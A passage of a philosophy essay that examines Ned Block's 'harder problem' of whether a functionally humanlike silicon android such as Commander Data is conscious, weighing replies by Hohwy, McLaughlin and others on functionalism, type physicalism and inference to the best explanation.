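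The same paper's argument about sleeping pills suggests another problem for disjunctivism. If we define dormitivity by listing the chemicals that cause sleep, any other chemical that caused sleep would be dormitive without being on the list. Adding "or anything else that causes sleep" would restore the functional definition. Similarly, if pain is N or C, a third being with a hydraulic brain cannot be in pain, even though we had no better reason to include C than to include the state of its fluid that plays the same role. Adding "or any other state that plays the role" would turn disjunctivism into functionalism.

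Block's other argument is that disjunctivism rules out questions a phenomenal realist wants to keep open. She may wonder why C feels like pain to Data, rather than like an itch or nothing at all. If pain is the property of being in N or C, the question makes no more sense than asking why Twain was Clemens. Block finds it hard to imagine what grounds a phenomenal realist could have for believing that such questions have no answers. Since physicalism is only her default view, she might prefer a non-physicalist theory that offered some hope of an answer.

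Taken alone, this argument would count against every identity, because they all rule out questions in the same way. If pain is N, for example, we cannot ask why N feels like pain. Block answers that we accept identities because they explain *other* things. "Water is H2O" explains a great deal, despite the questions it rules out. The argument against "pain is N or C" therefore depends on his earlier claim that the disjunction explains nothing.

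### Superficialism and the pitch of sounds

A superficialist avoids these difficulties because she identifies consciousness with common-sense functional organisation, which humans and Data clearly share. She thinks this identity is an empirical fact, whereas a deflationist would claim to have discovered it by analysing concepts. She therefore needs the kind of support that scientists have for "water is H2O".

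On the superficialist's view, pain is a kind of disposition, and dispositions can have causes. Block gives the example of spraying a bicycle lock with liquid nitrogen to make it fragile, which we can explain by what the cold does to the metal. A superficialist may be able to explain in a similar way how events in the brain cause someone to be in pain. Block leaves aside the harder question of whether dispositions themselves cause anything, such as whether a disposition to say "ouch" can make a person say it.

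Effects that common sense does not recognise are a problem for the superficialist. If pain changed how people hear pitch, for example, a pianist with toothache might say "ouch" and also hear her notes as slightly sharp. The superficialist needs a separate explanation for how she hears the notes, although the only relevant difference between the two effects is that people already knew about one of them.

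A superficialist could reply that the notes sound sharp because of the pianist's neurons and not because of her pain. Such a reply is reasonable for some effects. When a magnet disturbs a computer, we attribute the disturbance to the computer's circuits and not to the sum it is doing. But the superficialist needs a reason to draw the line between the effects of pain and the effects of its realiser exactly where common knowledge ends, and common knowledge depends on what people happen to notice. If villagers had noticed centuries ago that toothache makes church bells sound sharp, this effect would now be part of the common-sense role of pain, although human nervous systems would be no different.

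In his later paper, Block considers whether common sense might be right about the mind for a reason. Perhaps we have a sort of mental pipeline to the true nature of our mental states, through which we learn exactly which causes and effects matter. This would explain why common sense matches the nature of consciousness, but we would then have to explain how such a pipeline could exist.

A functionalist can avoid the objection by including the change in pitch in a more detailed functional role. She could then still argue that one theory should cover both humans and a silicon copy that matches them more closely.

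A single theory might also cover both beings only in part. Block notes that Sydney Shoemaker's assumptions lead to the view that whether a being is conscious depends on its functional organisation, while its particular feelings depend partly on its physical makeup. Data would then be conscious because he is organised as we are, but he would have none of our specific feelings because his brain is physically different, so his inner life might be strange to us. But we would still need evidence that consciousness in general is functional, and the evidence from humans supports this no better than it supports a fully biological view.

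### Unsupported but not false

Block says he has shown that disjunctivism and superficialism are "epistemically defective, not that they are false". He means that we have no idea how we could come to know that either is true. Disjunctivism, for example, is coherent. A single property in economics or meteorology may correspond to a mixed collection of physical properties, and so could a mental property.

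According to Block, the only physicalist hypothesis we can conceive of having a reason to accept is that all conscious beings share some deep, unified scientific property, which Data would lack. Block thinks we should not conclude from this that Data is not conscious. He imagines someone arguing at Data's trial that Data feels nothing, while admitting that this follows only if we ignore two theories we have no evidence against. Data could reasonably reply that the speaker's inability to think of a test does not show that Data lacks consciousness.

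Many critics objected that a mere possibility cannot threaten physicalism. We can imagine an object with mass travelling faster than light, but this does not threaten relativity, because if relativity is true there are no such objects. Similarly, they said, if physicalism is true there is no conscious Data. Block replies that relativity gives us a reason to believe nothing can travel faster than light, whereas physicalism gives us no reason to believe Data cannot be conscious, because it is compatible with both disjunctivism and superficialism.

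Block's claim that we have no evidence against these two theories does not fit well with his account of identities. If the explanatory success of "water is H2O" is a reason to believe it, then superficialism's failure to explain the change in pitch should be some reason to doubt superficialism. Block could accept this but say the reason is too weak to justify rejecting the theory. We would still not know whether Data is conscious, but explanatory failure would count against a theory, as explanatory success already counts in its favour.

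### Hohwy's reply

In *Evidence, Explanation, and Experience*, Jakob Hohwy (2004) objects that Block begs the question and ignores the possibility that explanation can guide discovery. He thinks the best explanation can both validate an interpretation of the evidence and lead us to discover consciousness in a creature with a different physical make-up.

We can develop the charge of begging the question from Block's remark that nobody could argue for disjunctivism without first deciding whether Data is conscious. He also thinks we could base a theory of consciousness partly on creatures like Data only if we already knew whether they were conscious. But we do not normally have to classify every case before we infer the best explanation. In Block's own example of the air above the glass, we did not have to establish that the molecules in the air were water before we could accept that water is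 H2O. We accept the identity because of everything it explains, and then use it to classify the molecules. If we had to classify them first, we could never apply the identity to a disputed case. A defender of Hohwy can complain that Block unreasonably demands that we classify Data first.

Hohwy (2011), in *Mind-brain identity and evidential insulation*, describes in more detail how evidence can support an identity. Scientists begin by collecting evidence that two things, such as water and H2O, occur together. Then they compare possible explanations of this evidence:

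- One of the two might cause the other. But neither occurs before the other, which makes this unlikely.
- Something else might cause both. But when we interfere with the bonds in H2O, the water always changes too, which we would not expect if they were separate effects of a common cause.
- They might be separate things connected by a basic law of nature. But such a law would fit badly with the rest of science.
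- God might have arranged for them to occur together. But this is very improbable to begin with, and it does not predict what happens when we interfere.

If water *is* H2O, all these findings are what we should expect. Properties of H2O also explain properties of water, such as its expansion. Identity is therefore the best explanation of the evidence. (Hohwy defends this kind of inference against Kim, who thinks that identities do no explanatory work.)

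Hohwy thinks we can reason in the same way about the brain. Conscious states occur at the same time as certain brain states, and when we change one, the other changes too. It would also be strange if basic laws of nature linked simple feelings to large assemblies of neurons. So the best explanation of the evidence is that the conscious states are those brain states.

This suggests a way to reconstruct an argument for consciousness in a silicon duplicate that shares our detailed organisation. The steps are a reconstruction, and the second differs from Hohwy's 2011 conclusion, because it concerns a functional state F where he has a brain state:

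1. In humans, we have good evidence that a certain pain occurs exactly when F does.
2. The best explanation of this evidence is that the pain is F.
3. The duplicate is sometimes in F.
4. So the duplicate sometimes feels this pain.

If this argument works, explanation does both things Hohwy claims for it. It lets us interpret the duplicate's cry, which could have been a sign of pain or only of an ersatz pain. It also lets us discover that the duplicate is conscious, since none of the premises assumes this.

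### The rival that the evidence leaves in place

The weak point of the reconstruction is the second step. On every rival view that Hohwy excludes, the conscious state and the brain state are two different things, so the evidence against those views does not help us decide whether the pain is N or F. If N is the only state that can realise F in a human, even an experimenter who interferes with the brain cannot remove one without the other. The reasoning that supports "pain is F" therefore supports "pain is N" equally well.

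Replacing N with chips that preserve F would give us a case of F without N, but, as in Tye's example of the surgeons, we could not tell from the patient's reports whether the pain had continued.

Hohwy's paper describes this kind of problem. He calls a thing evidentially insulated to the extent that we have few methods of detecting it. In his example, physicists study two imaginary kinds of particle, snarks and boojums. They can detect snarks in many ways, but they can detect boojums only by a certain vapour trail. They find that snarks and these trails always occur together, so they infer that snarks are boojums. Then someone points out that some of the trails might be vacant, with no boojum present. If half of a hundred trails were vacant, the physicists would have exactly the same observations, because they have no other way to check for boojums. Hohwy concludes that they should become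 less confident that snarks are boojums, even though they have found no positive evidence of vacant trails.

He uses this example in a discussion of human consciousness, and he thinks that a well-known argument against physicalism treats our experiences as more insulated than they are. The duplicate's consciousness would be harder to detect. Its behaviour corresponds to the vapour trail, but F guarantees that behaviour even if, as a doubter suggests, the duplicate is not conscious. So we cannot make up for any weakness in the evidence from humans by studying the duplicate, though this does not refute the reconstructed argument, which relies on the human evidence.

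### What the functional identity would explain about the duplicate

The duplicate's cries and reports of pain are no reason to prefer the functional identity to the neural one, since both sides can explain them by the duplicate's organisation. The functional identity might still be preferable if it explains something else about the duplicate that the neural one does not.

As an example of more complex behaviour, Block imagines asking Data whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow. We answer by comparing how the colours look to us, and our experiences of colour are related to one another in many ways. Data's internal states must have a similar structure for him to answer as we do. Block thinks anyone who appreciates this should take seriously the possibility that Data experiences colours too. But the structure of his states explains his answer even if he does not experience colours.

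We cannot tell from the duplicate's organisation alone whether it feels pain. If it does, the functional identity explains why, and the neural identity is false. But we can count this in favour of the functional identity only if we already accept that the duplicate feels pain. If it feels nothing, the neural identity leaves no pain unexplained. The original argument seemed persuasive because it compared the theories by how well they explain two similar cries. They explain the cries equally well and differ only over whether the duplicate's cry expresses pain.

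Counting the duplicate as conscious doesn't explain anything else we can observe, unlike counting the molecules in the air above the glass as water. If we count those molecules as water, we can explain why the level in the glass falls and why drops of water form on a cold window, and we can observe both without first deciding whether the air contains water.

A defender of Hohwy could reply that we do not need a separate observation in every new case. We know that any H2O on a distant planet is water, even if nobody can collect or drink it, because we have other reasons to accept that water is H2O. This is a good reply to the demand that we first decide whether Data is conscious. If we had established in humans that pain is F, we could conclude that the duplicate feels pain without testing it. But we have not established this, because the human evidence does not favour F over N.

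Such evidence might come from the structure of our own experiences. Hohwy suggests that properties of brain states can explain how conscious states are related to one another, perhaps including why orange looks more like red than like green. A functionalist could argue that this depends on how the brain's states are organised and not on what they are made of, so that F explains the similarity and the biology is irrelevant. This argument is promising because it concerns something we know about ourselves and assumes nothing about the duplicate. But, as with the shifting receptive fields, a defender of the neural hypothesis can accept the same explanation, since the neural states have the organisation that the functionalist describes.

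### Shared mechanisms and shared feelings

In a footnote to his later paper, Block refers to Hohwy's article, and to one by McLaughlin, for "a different point of view". The note follows his argument that if Data felt exactly as we do, we would have to accept a form of dualism. Block thinks that for a physicalist, any similarity between two feelings must hold because of some physical similarity, and Data shares no suitable physical property with us. Data might still consist entirely of ordinary matter and have no soul, but nothing physical would explain why his pain felt like ours.

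If Block is right, counting Data as conscious would make our theory *less* unified. We might have a physical explanation of why all human pains feel alike, but we would need something else to explain why Data's pain feels the same.

A functionalist will reply that not every similarity needs a physical basis, since an electronic and a hydraulic computer can both add. Block agrees about adding, but he considers it a rather nominal category, somewhat like jade. He thinks a shared feeling is a deeper similarity, and that the common-sense organisation we share with Data is too superficial to account for it. This is plausible, but it is less clear that the detailed organisation we would share with a closer copy is also superficial, since it might appear in the laws of a completed psychology. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether such organisation could be the basis of a shared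 feeling, and a preference for unified theories does not settle that question.

We might also find a single theory of consciousness that covers both humans and some silicon beings without accepting functionalism. Physically very different substances can have the same temperature, and Block credits Kim with suggesting that the physical basis of pain could likewise be abstract enough for humans and octopuses to share. In his original paper, Block mentions the possibility that human consciousness involves certain oscillations that could also occur in silicon. He also imagines scientists using a virus to replace the DNA in people's cells and finding no noticeable effect on their consciousness. We would then have reason to think that a creature with our brain mechanisms but different DNA was conscious.

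In cases like these, we would discover consciousness in an unfamiliar creature by applying an explanation developed by studying humans, much as Hohwy proposes. But Block's problem would arise again for a silicon duplicate that had our organisation but lacked the oscillations. We would have to decide whether consciousness depended on the oscillations or on the organisation they helped to realise.

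A defender of the neural hypothesis can also use the reconstructed argument. She would say that a certain pain occurs in humans exactly when N does, and that the best explanation is that the pain is N. Since the duplicate is never in N, she would conclude that it never feels this pain. She would reach this conclusion by inference to the best explanation, without deciding beforehand whether the duplicate is conscious.

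## McLaughlin's replies to Block

Brian McLaughlin uses inference to the best explanation to defend a version of the neural hypothesis, and he concludes that Commander Data is not conscious. He first answered Block at a conference in 2001. In 2003 he published *A Naturalist-Phenomenal Realist Response to Block's Harder Problem*, a title that puts him in the same camp as Block, and he returned to Data in a 2019 chapter, *Could an Android Be Sentient?*

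McLaughlin's view extends to silicon beings in general. *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, which he wrote with Rose, notes that he thinks a conscious silicon robot is probably metaphysically impossible, meaning there could not be one even if the laws of nature were different. The paper does not argue for this, and it accepts that we can coherently conceive of such a robot.

McLaughlin accepts that a being someone built could be conscious. He and Rose imagine scientists who assemble a human sperm and egg from basic molecules. The resulting child, Art, is an artefact, but no physical examination could distinguish Art from other babies, and McLaughlin and Rose have no doubt that Art would be conscious. Hofmann, by contrast, denies consciousness to robots because of their history.

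They also think that material may matter to feeling in a way that it does not to intelligence, and that we may well build genuinely intelligent robots. Block similarly holds, as Pautz and Stoljar explain, that Data has beliefs and desires because Data has the right functional properties. Block and McLaughlin disagree only about what we should say about Data's feelings.

### The explanatory argument for type physicalism

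McLaughlin is a type physicalist, which means he thinks that each type of conscious state is identical to a type of physical state. In The Montreal Review's *Brian McLaughlin On the Problem of Consciousness*, an interview, he describes the hard problem as the problem of how subjective experiences relate to brain states and events. A type physicalist answers that they are the same thing. McLaughlin supports this answer by inference to the best explanation. We can spell out the reasoning as follows:

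1. People have a certain experience exactly when they are in a certain type of neural state.
2. We should prefer a theory on which this is not a coincidence.
3. The theory that the experience is the neural state fits the correlation into a simpler and more coherent account of the world than its rivals do.
4. We have no stronger reason to reject that theory.
5. So the experience is probably the neural state.

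Premise 1 is a forecast, because neuroscientists have not established a correlation this exact for any experience. They have proposed candidates, such as Francis Crick and Christof Koch's idea that visual experience involves a certain oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus. Brains also differ from person to person, so the neural type has to be broad enough to cover everyone who has the experience. A functionalist will ask why it should be broad enough to include every human brain but not silicon chips.

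For premise 3, McLaughlin needs a standard for comparing theories. McLaughlin and Rose say that the best we can hope for is a theory that is credible and superior to its competitors "on grounds of overall coherence and overall simplicity". The theory has to fit both the physical facts and our considered judgements about consciousness. McLaughlin therefore applies simplicity to our whole theory of the world, not to a single hypothesis about pain. A dualist who posits basic laws connecting neural states with separate experiences has more basic laws than a type physicalist, who needs no law to connect a state with itself.

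Premise 4 is controversial because some philosophers think they can prove that experiences are not physical. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who grows up in a black-and-white room and learns every physical and functional fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson inferred that there are facts about experience beyond the physical and functional ones.

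Block rejects this argument, although he disagrees with McLaughlin about Data. He points out that we can think about one thing in two ways. A person with a cramp can think of it as a sudden muscle contraction, or she can attend to how it feels and think of it as "this thing in my leg". She can also think about the *feeling* of the cramp in two ways, by describing her brain state or by attending to the feeling. Mary already knew the relevant fact under a scientific description, and she gains a new concept of that fact when she leaves the room.

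However, Block thinks this removes only part of the puzzle, because we still have no idea how a concept of an oscillation and a concept of a feeling could pick out the same thing. He compares us to physicists before Einstein, who could not have understood how mass and energy might be the same. He therefore thinks we are in a much worse position to accept "this experience is that oscillation" than to accept "water is H2O". McLaughlin can reply that our failure to understand how an identity could be true is not evidence that it is false. This is correct, but McLaughlin's argument depends on how well theories explain, and a theory that leaves us with this puzzle is a less satisfying explanation than the chemist's theory of water.

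### Whether identities explain correlations

Closer to Truth's *McLaughlin's Neurobiologicalism* lists, among the main challenges to his position, whether identity really explains what an experience is like. Jaegwon Kim raised a related objection to premise 3, arguing that an identity cannot explain a correlation. If pain is N, then "pain occurs exactly when N occurs" reports the same fact as "pain occurs exactly when pain occurs", which is trivial and needs no explanation. On Kim's view, the type physicalist has denied that there are two things to correlate rather than explained the correlation.

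One reply appeals to ordinary cases, such as Block's example of Mark Twain. When historians learn that Twain was Samuel Clemens, they understand why the two lived in the same city and married women with the same name. Kim can answer that the historians have discovered there was only one man with one wife, so there was never a coincidence to explain.

This seems to be partly a dispute about the word "explain". Even if Kim is right about the word, a correlation can be evidence for an identity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers check ten times whether a person is in pain and whether she is in N, and the answers agree every time. If the two states were unconnected and each check had an even chance of agreeing, the probability of ten agreements would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If pain is N, the probability is 1. The agreement therefore favours the identity over no connection by about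 a thousand to one, whether or not we say the identity explains it.

But a dualist who believes in a law that connects pain with N also expects ten agreements out of ten. The likelihoods don't favor type physicalism over her view, so the type physicalist has to argue that his theory is better because it doesn't need the law. His case against dualism therefore depends more on simplicity than the phrase "best explanation" suggests.

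Identities may also help us explain other things. If N causes moaning and pain is N, we can explain why *pain* causes moaning, not just why something that accompanies pain does. Kim would say that the neural facts do all the explaining here and that the identity only lets us write "pain" where we had written "N". Block could accept this, because for him it is enough that we could not explain what pain does without accepting the identity.

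### Whether the argument favours a neural state

Kim's objection applies equally to "pain is N" and "pain is F", where F is the functional state, so it does not help us choose between them. McLaughlin's argument does not help us choose either, since a functionalist can repeat all five steps with F in place of N. She too identifies the pain with something already present and so needs no extra law, which means that simplicity counts against dualism but not against functionalism.

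The two identities differ in what would refute them. Block notes that pain cannot be a certain brain state if any creature without that state feels pain, even if the creature's pain plays a slightly different role from ours. A single case of pain in a silicon being would therefore refute the claim that pain is N. The type physicalist denies that there are such cases, and we do not know how to check whether there are.

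McLaughlin could argue that we should treat pain as we treat water. A liquid that looks and tastes like water is not water unless it is H2O, and a silicon state that plays the role of pain would not be pain. Block thinks the comparison fails because, on the phenomenal realist's view, a Martian's state is conscious if it feels like something, whatever it is made of. So we can't ignore how the state feels when deciding whether it is conscious, the way a chemist can ignore how a liquid looks and tastes when deciding whether it is water.

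This does not refute type physicalism, since type physicalists can say that nothing without the right neural state feels like anything. But it shows that they need a further argument to get from "human pain is N" to "all pain is N". Chemists made a similar step when they identified all water with H2O. They could do so partly because they had meant to track a hidden likeness in composition, whereas a person who thinks about "this feeling" means to track the feeling.

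### Human babies and robot babies

McLaughlin responded to Block at a 2001 meeting of the Sociedad Filosófica Ibero Americana. According to Block's summary, he argued that we already care more about material than about function when we decide who is conscious. Block had treated Data's functional similarity to us as itself a reason to think that he is conscious. McLaughlin replied that functional similarity supports this conclusion only indirectly. When another person winces and complains, her behaviour is evidence that she is like us in her intrinsic physical nature, and this likeness is our ground for thinking that she has a mind. Once we find out what Data is made of, his behaviour is no longer evidence that he is like us in this way.

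McLaughlin argued that we readily ascribe consciousness to human babies, although they function very differently from adults, because we have independent evidence that they share the relevant physical properties with us. The same reasoning applies, though less strongly, to other mammals such as rabbits. He thought that a robot's functional equivalence to a baby or a rabbit would give us little reason to think it was conscious. We are also confident that a paralysed patient with Alzheimer's disease still has sensory experiences, although the patient functions very differently from us. McLaughlin concluded that material constitution and structure trump function, and that if Data is unlike us in the relevant physical respects, we should conclude that he is not conscious.

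John Stuart Mill proposed a similar solution to the problem of other minds in 1865. In the passage McLaughlin and Rose quote, he says he believes that other people have feelings "because, first, they have bodies like me", and then mentions their outward behaviour. Mill treated body and behaviour as separate considerations, whereas in McLaughlin's version behaviour matters because it is evidence about the body.

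These examples are persuasive against the view that only outward behaviour matters, but less so against a functionalist who cares about the detailed organisation of the brain, because the baby and the patient share much of that organisation with us. The table shows how a functionalist might describe the cases.

| Being | Biology like ours? | Common-sense roles like ours? | Detailed organisation like ours? | Conscious, according to McLaughlin? |
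|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baby | Yes | Only a few | To a large extent | Yes |
| Rabbit | To a large extent | Some | To some extent | Yes |
| Paralysed patient with Alzheimer's | Yes | Only a few | To a large extent | Yes |
| Commander Data | No | Yes | No reason to think so | No |
| Closer silicon duplicate | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In every case where McLaughlin says yes, the being has both a biology like ours and at least some of our detailed organisation. So we can't tell from our confidence about babies which of the two we are relying on. Thomas Nagel's bat is a similar case. Bats differ from us functionally because they perceive by echolocation, but Block points out that they share the mammalian physical basis of sensation. To tell which we are relying on, we need a being that has only one of the two, and among these examples only the silicon duplicate has our detailed organisation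 without our biology.

Whether McLaughlin's robot baby is another such being depends on how we read the example. If the robot only cries and kicks as a baby does, most functionalists can agree that we have little reason to think it conscious. If its chips reproduce all the information processing in a baby's brain, it is a small silicon duplicate, and a functionalist will not accept that we have little reason to think it conscious.

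### From losing a reason to denying consciousness

Even if we lose our evidence that Data is conscious, it also does not follow that he lacks consciousness. Suppose a wall looks red and someone then tells you that a red light is shining on it. You lose your reason to think the wall is red without gaining a reason to think it is white.

An example with invented numbers makes the gap clearer. Before we know what Data is, we may be 99 per cent sure that he has a human body. If he has one, we take it as certain that he is conscious. Let *q* be the probability that he is conscious if he does not have one. The probability that he is conscious is then:

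0.99 + 0.01 × *q*

When we discover the chips, the probability that Data is conscious falls to *q*. It falls from 0.995 if *q* is 0.5, and from about 0.99 if *q* is 0.02. We lose our evidence in both cases, but we should conclude that Data is not conscious only in the second. We cannot work out how low *q* should be from the comparison with babies.

Type physicalism would supply the missing step, because anyone who is confident that only N-like states are conscious should give *q* a low value. But then the attribution argument depends on the explanatory argument, which has so far given us no reason to prefer N to F. McLaughlin might instead say that, as with toasters, we deny consciousness to anything unless we have some reason to attribute it. This seems right for toasters, but it is harder to apply to Data, because his states have a complicated structure that corresponds to the structure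 of our experiences.

### Block's three answers

Block gives three answers to the 2001 response. In the first, he accepts for the sake of argument that material constitution trumps function, but says we still cannot conclude that Data is unlike us in the way that matters. Data shares with us what disjunctivism and superficialism take to be the basis of consciousness, and Block says McLaughlin gave no reason to think either view is false. If the word "intrinsic" is supposed to exclude them, Block says, McLaughlin needs to argue for that.

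If this answer relied on disjunctive properties alone, it would apply to laptops too. We share with any laptop the property of being in N or in a certain state of that laptop's circuits. Block takes it as beyond doubt that laptops are not conscious, so a shared disjunctive property is not enough to keep the question about Data open. The difference must be that Data is functionally like us. But McLaughlin claims that functional likeness matters only as evidence of physical likeness, and we know that Data lacks the physical likeness. So Block's first answer is not enough without the other two.

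In his second answer, Block agrees that a substantial part of our belief in other minds depends on an inference to a common material basis, but he denies that all of it does. We infer like causes from like effects, and if the causes turn out to differ in material, they may still be alike in being conscious. Consciousness might be the common cause of Data's behaviour and ours, even if its material basis is disjunctive or superficial, or if it has none.

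Earlier in the same paper, Block denied that we are *entitled* to infer conscious causes from Data's behaviour. This is consistent with his point here, because he claims only that a conscious common cause "remains open". That is enough to resist McLaughlin's conclusion that Data is not conscious, but it gives us little reason to think that he is. McLaughlin could reply that the same possibility remains open for the robot rabbit, and that we do not normally take it seriously in that case. Whether this is a good reply depends again on how similar the robot rabbit is to a real one inside.

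Block's third answer is that we can't easily separate function from material structure when gathering evidence. His example is colour vision, where scientists worked out the basic plan before they knew the physiology. If Data describes colours as we do, we have some reason to think his machinery has a similar plan. Engineers who opened his head would find no neurons, but they might find three kinds of light sensor that feed two channels, one for red against green and one for blue against yellow.

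This seems to be the most effective of the three answers, because it challenges McLaughlin's assumption about what functional similarity is evidence for. He is right that finding the chips removes our evidence that Data has a human-like body, but we still have evidence that Data shares an abstract plan with us, and this plan is a fact about how the machinery is put together. Since McLaughlin says that Data is unlike us in the relevant physical respects, he needs to explain why sharing this plan is not a relevant similarity.

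Block's conclusion is closer to McLaughlin's than these answers suggest. He calls a view the "subjective default" if our background information gives us rational ground to believe it when we ignore "escape hatches" such as disjunctivism and superficialism. Escape hatches are views that we have no evidence against and no idea how to test. Block says the subjective default is that Data is not conscious, so he and McLaughlin agree about what we should believe if the escape hatches are ruled out. Block doesn't rule them out because he thinks we have no evidence against them, but by 2019 McLaughlin was arguing that we do have evidence against superficialism.

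### What people say about robot babies

McLaughlin and Rose later tested the baby comparison on members of the public. They were arguing against the claim that, given the laws of nature, any two beings with the same behavioural dispositions have the same feelings. They think a silicon baby or koala is a counterexample, because it could behave exactly like a real one but would feel nothing. They say that someone who destroyed a robot baby should not be charged with murder, because the act would not end a mental life.

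In their first study, participants read about a Japanese company that builds robot babies so that teenagers can practise looking after a child. The robots have silicon chips instead of neurons, but nobody who spent a day with one could tell it from a real baby by its looks or behaviour. In one example, a bee stings both Jane, a normal baby, and Jane-R, a robot that looks just like her. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that each feels pain, and answered similar questions about itches, warmth and pressure. They also rated koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps, each paired with a robot copy.

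McLaughlin and Rose excluded people who had misunderstood the story, which left 81 of 100 participants. These participants attributed feelings much more readily to the living things than to the robots. In a second study with 170 participants, McLaughlin and Rose added a short test of whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. Participants who passed tended to be even less willing to attribute feelings to the robots. The effect was small, but it counts against the suggestion that people deny feelings to robots only because they haven't thought about it.

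McLaughlin and Rose accept that people may be mistaken, but they think such judgements deserve some weight because a theory of consciousness has to fit our considered judgements as well as the physical facts. The Venus flytrap results cast doubt on how much weight these particular judgements deserve. More participants attributed feelings to the plant than to the robot baby, though McLaughlin and Rose see no reason to think that a Venus flytrap feels anything. They suggest, but have not tested, that people regard the plant as more like us in what it is made of. If they are right, the same habit of thought leads people to deny feelings to the robot and to attribute them to a plant.

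The studies also do not address the silicon duplicate. Participants learned that the robots looked and behaved like living things but had a very different internal structure. They were not told about a being that shares our functional organisation but is made of another material. McLaughlin and Rose want to know whether people think material matters even when two beings share a common-sense functional organisation, as we and Data do. They expect this to be hard to test, because people who have not studied philosophy of mind would first have to grasp the idea of such a duplicate. Even that study would not cover a closer duplicate that also shares our detailed functional organisation.

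### The argument of 2019

*Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block’s Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, in Phillips's review, is the source for the following outline of McLaughlin's 2019 argument:

1. We could have a positive reason to generalise from our own case to Data only if superficialism were true.
2. Superficialism is false.
3. So we have no positive reason to think that Data is conscious, and his radically different physical make-up is a basic reason to deny that he is.

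Premise 2 is a reply to Block's claim that we have no evidence against superficialism. McLaughlin offers two reasons for the premise. One is Block's own example of an artificial body that a billion people control by radio. If the system has our common-sense organisation and feels nothing, consciousness is not that organisation.

Phillips finds it unclear why McLaughlin is so sure that the system feels nothing. McLaughlin warns that our minds have "hair trigger" mechanisms that make us see feelings where there are none, for example when something has a face or moves like an animal. Phillips replies that we also make the opposite mistake. People tend to dehumanise others when they focus on how different those others are, and a system made of a billion people with radios is about as different from a normal person as anything could be, so we may be biased against attributing consciousness to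 it.

Block is also more cautious about the example than McLaughlin. In 1978 he wrote that it was "not an overwhelmingly powerful argument", and he gave it weight only alongside a positive argument against common-sense functionalism. In his reply to McLaughlin, he denies that we have any conception of how to find out that such systems are conscious. But Phillips points out that in his reply to Tye in the same book, Block says outright that the system has no experiences.

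### Experience without its usual role

McLaughlin's other reason comes from real patients. If a person can have an experience while nothing in her plays its common-sense role, the experience can't be that role. Some surgical patients become conscious under anaesthesia while drugs prevent them from moving, so they may feel pain without crying out or pulling away. People with total locked-in syndrome are conscious but cannot move even their eyes.

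Phillips agrees that these people have experiences, but he doubts that the role is completely absent. The common-sense role of pain includes its effects on other mental states as well as on behaviour. A patient who is in pain and can do nothing about it may be terrified and have traumatic memories afterwards. McLaughlin acknowledges this but replies that in many cases the effects on other mental states are also very sparse. One example is a newborn baby whose autonomic system, which controls functions such as heart rate, has shut down entirely. Phillips answers that it is much less clear what the baby experiences in such a case than what patients experience when more of the role remains.

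The superficialist can also reply using Sydney Shoemaker's notion of "paradigmatic embodiment", which Block mentions in his answer to McLaughlin. She first describes the role of pain in a normally embodied individual, such as a healthy adult. She then says that another individual is in pain if its brain is in a state that would play this role if the brain were part of a normal body and its internal structure were unchanged. A brain in a vat can therefore be in pain even though it cannot cry out. So can a paralysed patient, because the state of her brain would make her cry out if her nerves and muscles worked.

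The reply works well for paralysis, because the missing part of the role lies outside the brain. It works less well when the damage is in the brain itself, because the superficialist is not allowed to imagine the brain repaired. The Alzheimer's patient in McLaughlin's 2001 response is paralysed and has dementia, so normal nerves and muscles would restore only some of what is missing. But they might restore enough, since people with dementia who can move still moan and pull away when something hurts. McLaughlin would need a patient who clearly feels pain and whose brain would produce none of the usual effects even in a healthy body. Phillips concludes that the case against superficialism is indecisive, and that the argument for denying that Data is conscious is therefore indecisive too.

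Even clear cases of experience without its role would show only that the role is not necessary for the experience. To conclude that Data is conscious, we need only the claim that the role is enough. Finding someone who fell asleep without barbiturates does not refute the claim that barbiturates are enough to cause sleep. Only the system of a billion people, which supposedly has the role without the experience, counts against the claim that the role is enough, and that is the example that depends on a disputed intuition.

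This also makes premise 1 doubtful. Superficialism is an identity claim, so an experience without its role would refute it. But someone could give up the identity and still hold that, by a law of nature, whatever has the common-sense organisation is conscious. McLaughlin and Rose think David Chalmers seems to have held such a view in 1996. They reject it but do not argue against it in their paper. A physicalist may dislike the extra law, and McLaughlin's appeal to overall simplicity could help him here. But he would then be rejecting the law because it complicates our theory, not because of anything that happens to patients under anaesthesia.

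If McLaughlin's two reasons succeed, they give us *a* reason to deny that Data is conscious. But Block already granted that a silicon brain may be such a reason. He denied only that it is a ground for rational belief. To disagree with him, McLaughlin has to show that the physical difference is enough for us to know that Data feels nothing, not just that it makes this more likely.

### Applying the argument to a closer duplicate

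The 2019 argument as it stands does not cover a silicon being that shares our detailed psychological organisation, because a psychofunctionalist need not be a superficialist. McLaughlin would have to argue that we could generalise to this duplicate only if its organisation were the basis of consciousness, and then show that it is not. Patients who cannot move are not evidence that it is not, because their brains may still process information in the way that accompanies pain in everyone else, and as long as N is present, any state that N realises is present too.

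Without such evidence, a functionalist can argue in the same way for the opposite conclusion. She can say that we could have a positive reason to exclude the duplicate only if consciousness depended on our biology, that nobody has shown that it does, and that the shared organisation is therefore a basic reason to count the duplicate as conscious. McLaughlin would reply that she has not shown that the biology is irrelevant. That is true, but he has not shown that the organisation is insufficient. Each of them treats one similarity or difference between the duplicate and us as decisive until someone proves otherwise, and inference to the best explanation does not settle which of them has to provide the proof.

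## Attempts to break the tie with evidence

Better evidence for either side could end the argument between functionalists and defenders of the neural hypothesis over who has the burden of proof. The evidence from humans so far seems to favour neither side, but several recent writers have suggested where to look for more. Two proposals start from how we infer experiences in other beings, and the rest start from the brain.

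### Combining analogy with explanation

Mckilliam, in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, distinguishes two ways explanation can support a conclusion. If the street is wet in the morning, we infer that it rained, because rain would explain the water. Someone who bites into a hot chilli may infer that the others on the bush are hot too, but their heat doesn't explain anything she has observed. She relies instead on the fact that chillies from one plant contain similar amounts of capsaicin, the chemical that makes them hot. Mckilliam calls this *analogical abduction*, an argument from analogy that relies on a mechanism that makes things alike. It fails if that mechanism is missing, for example because a gardener has grafted another variety onto one side of the bush.

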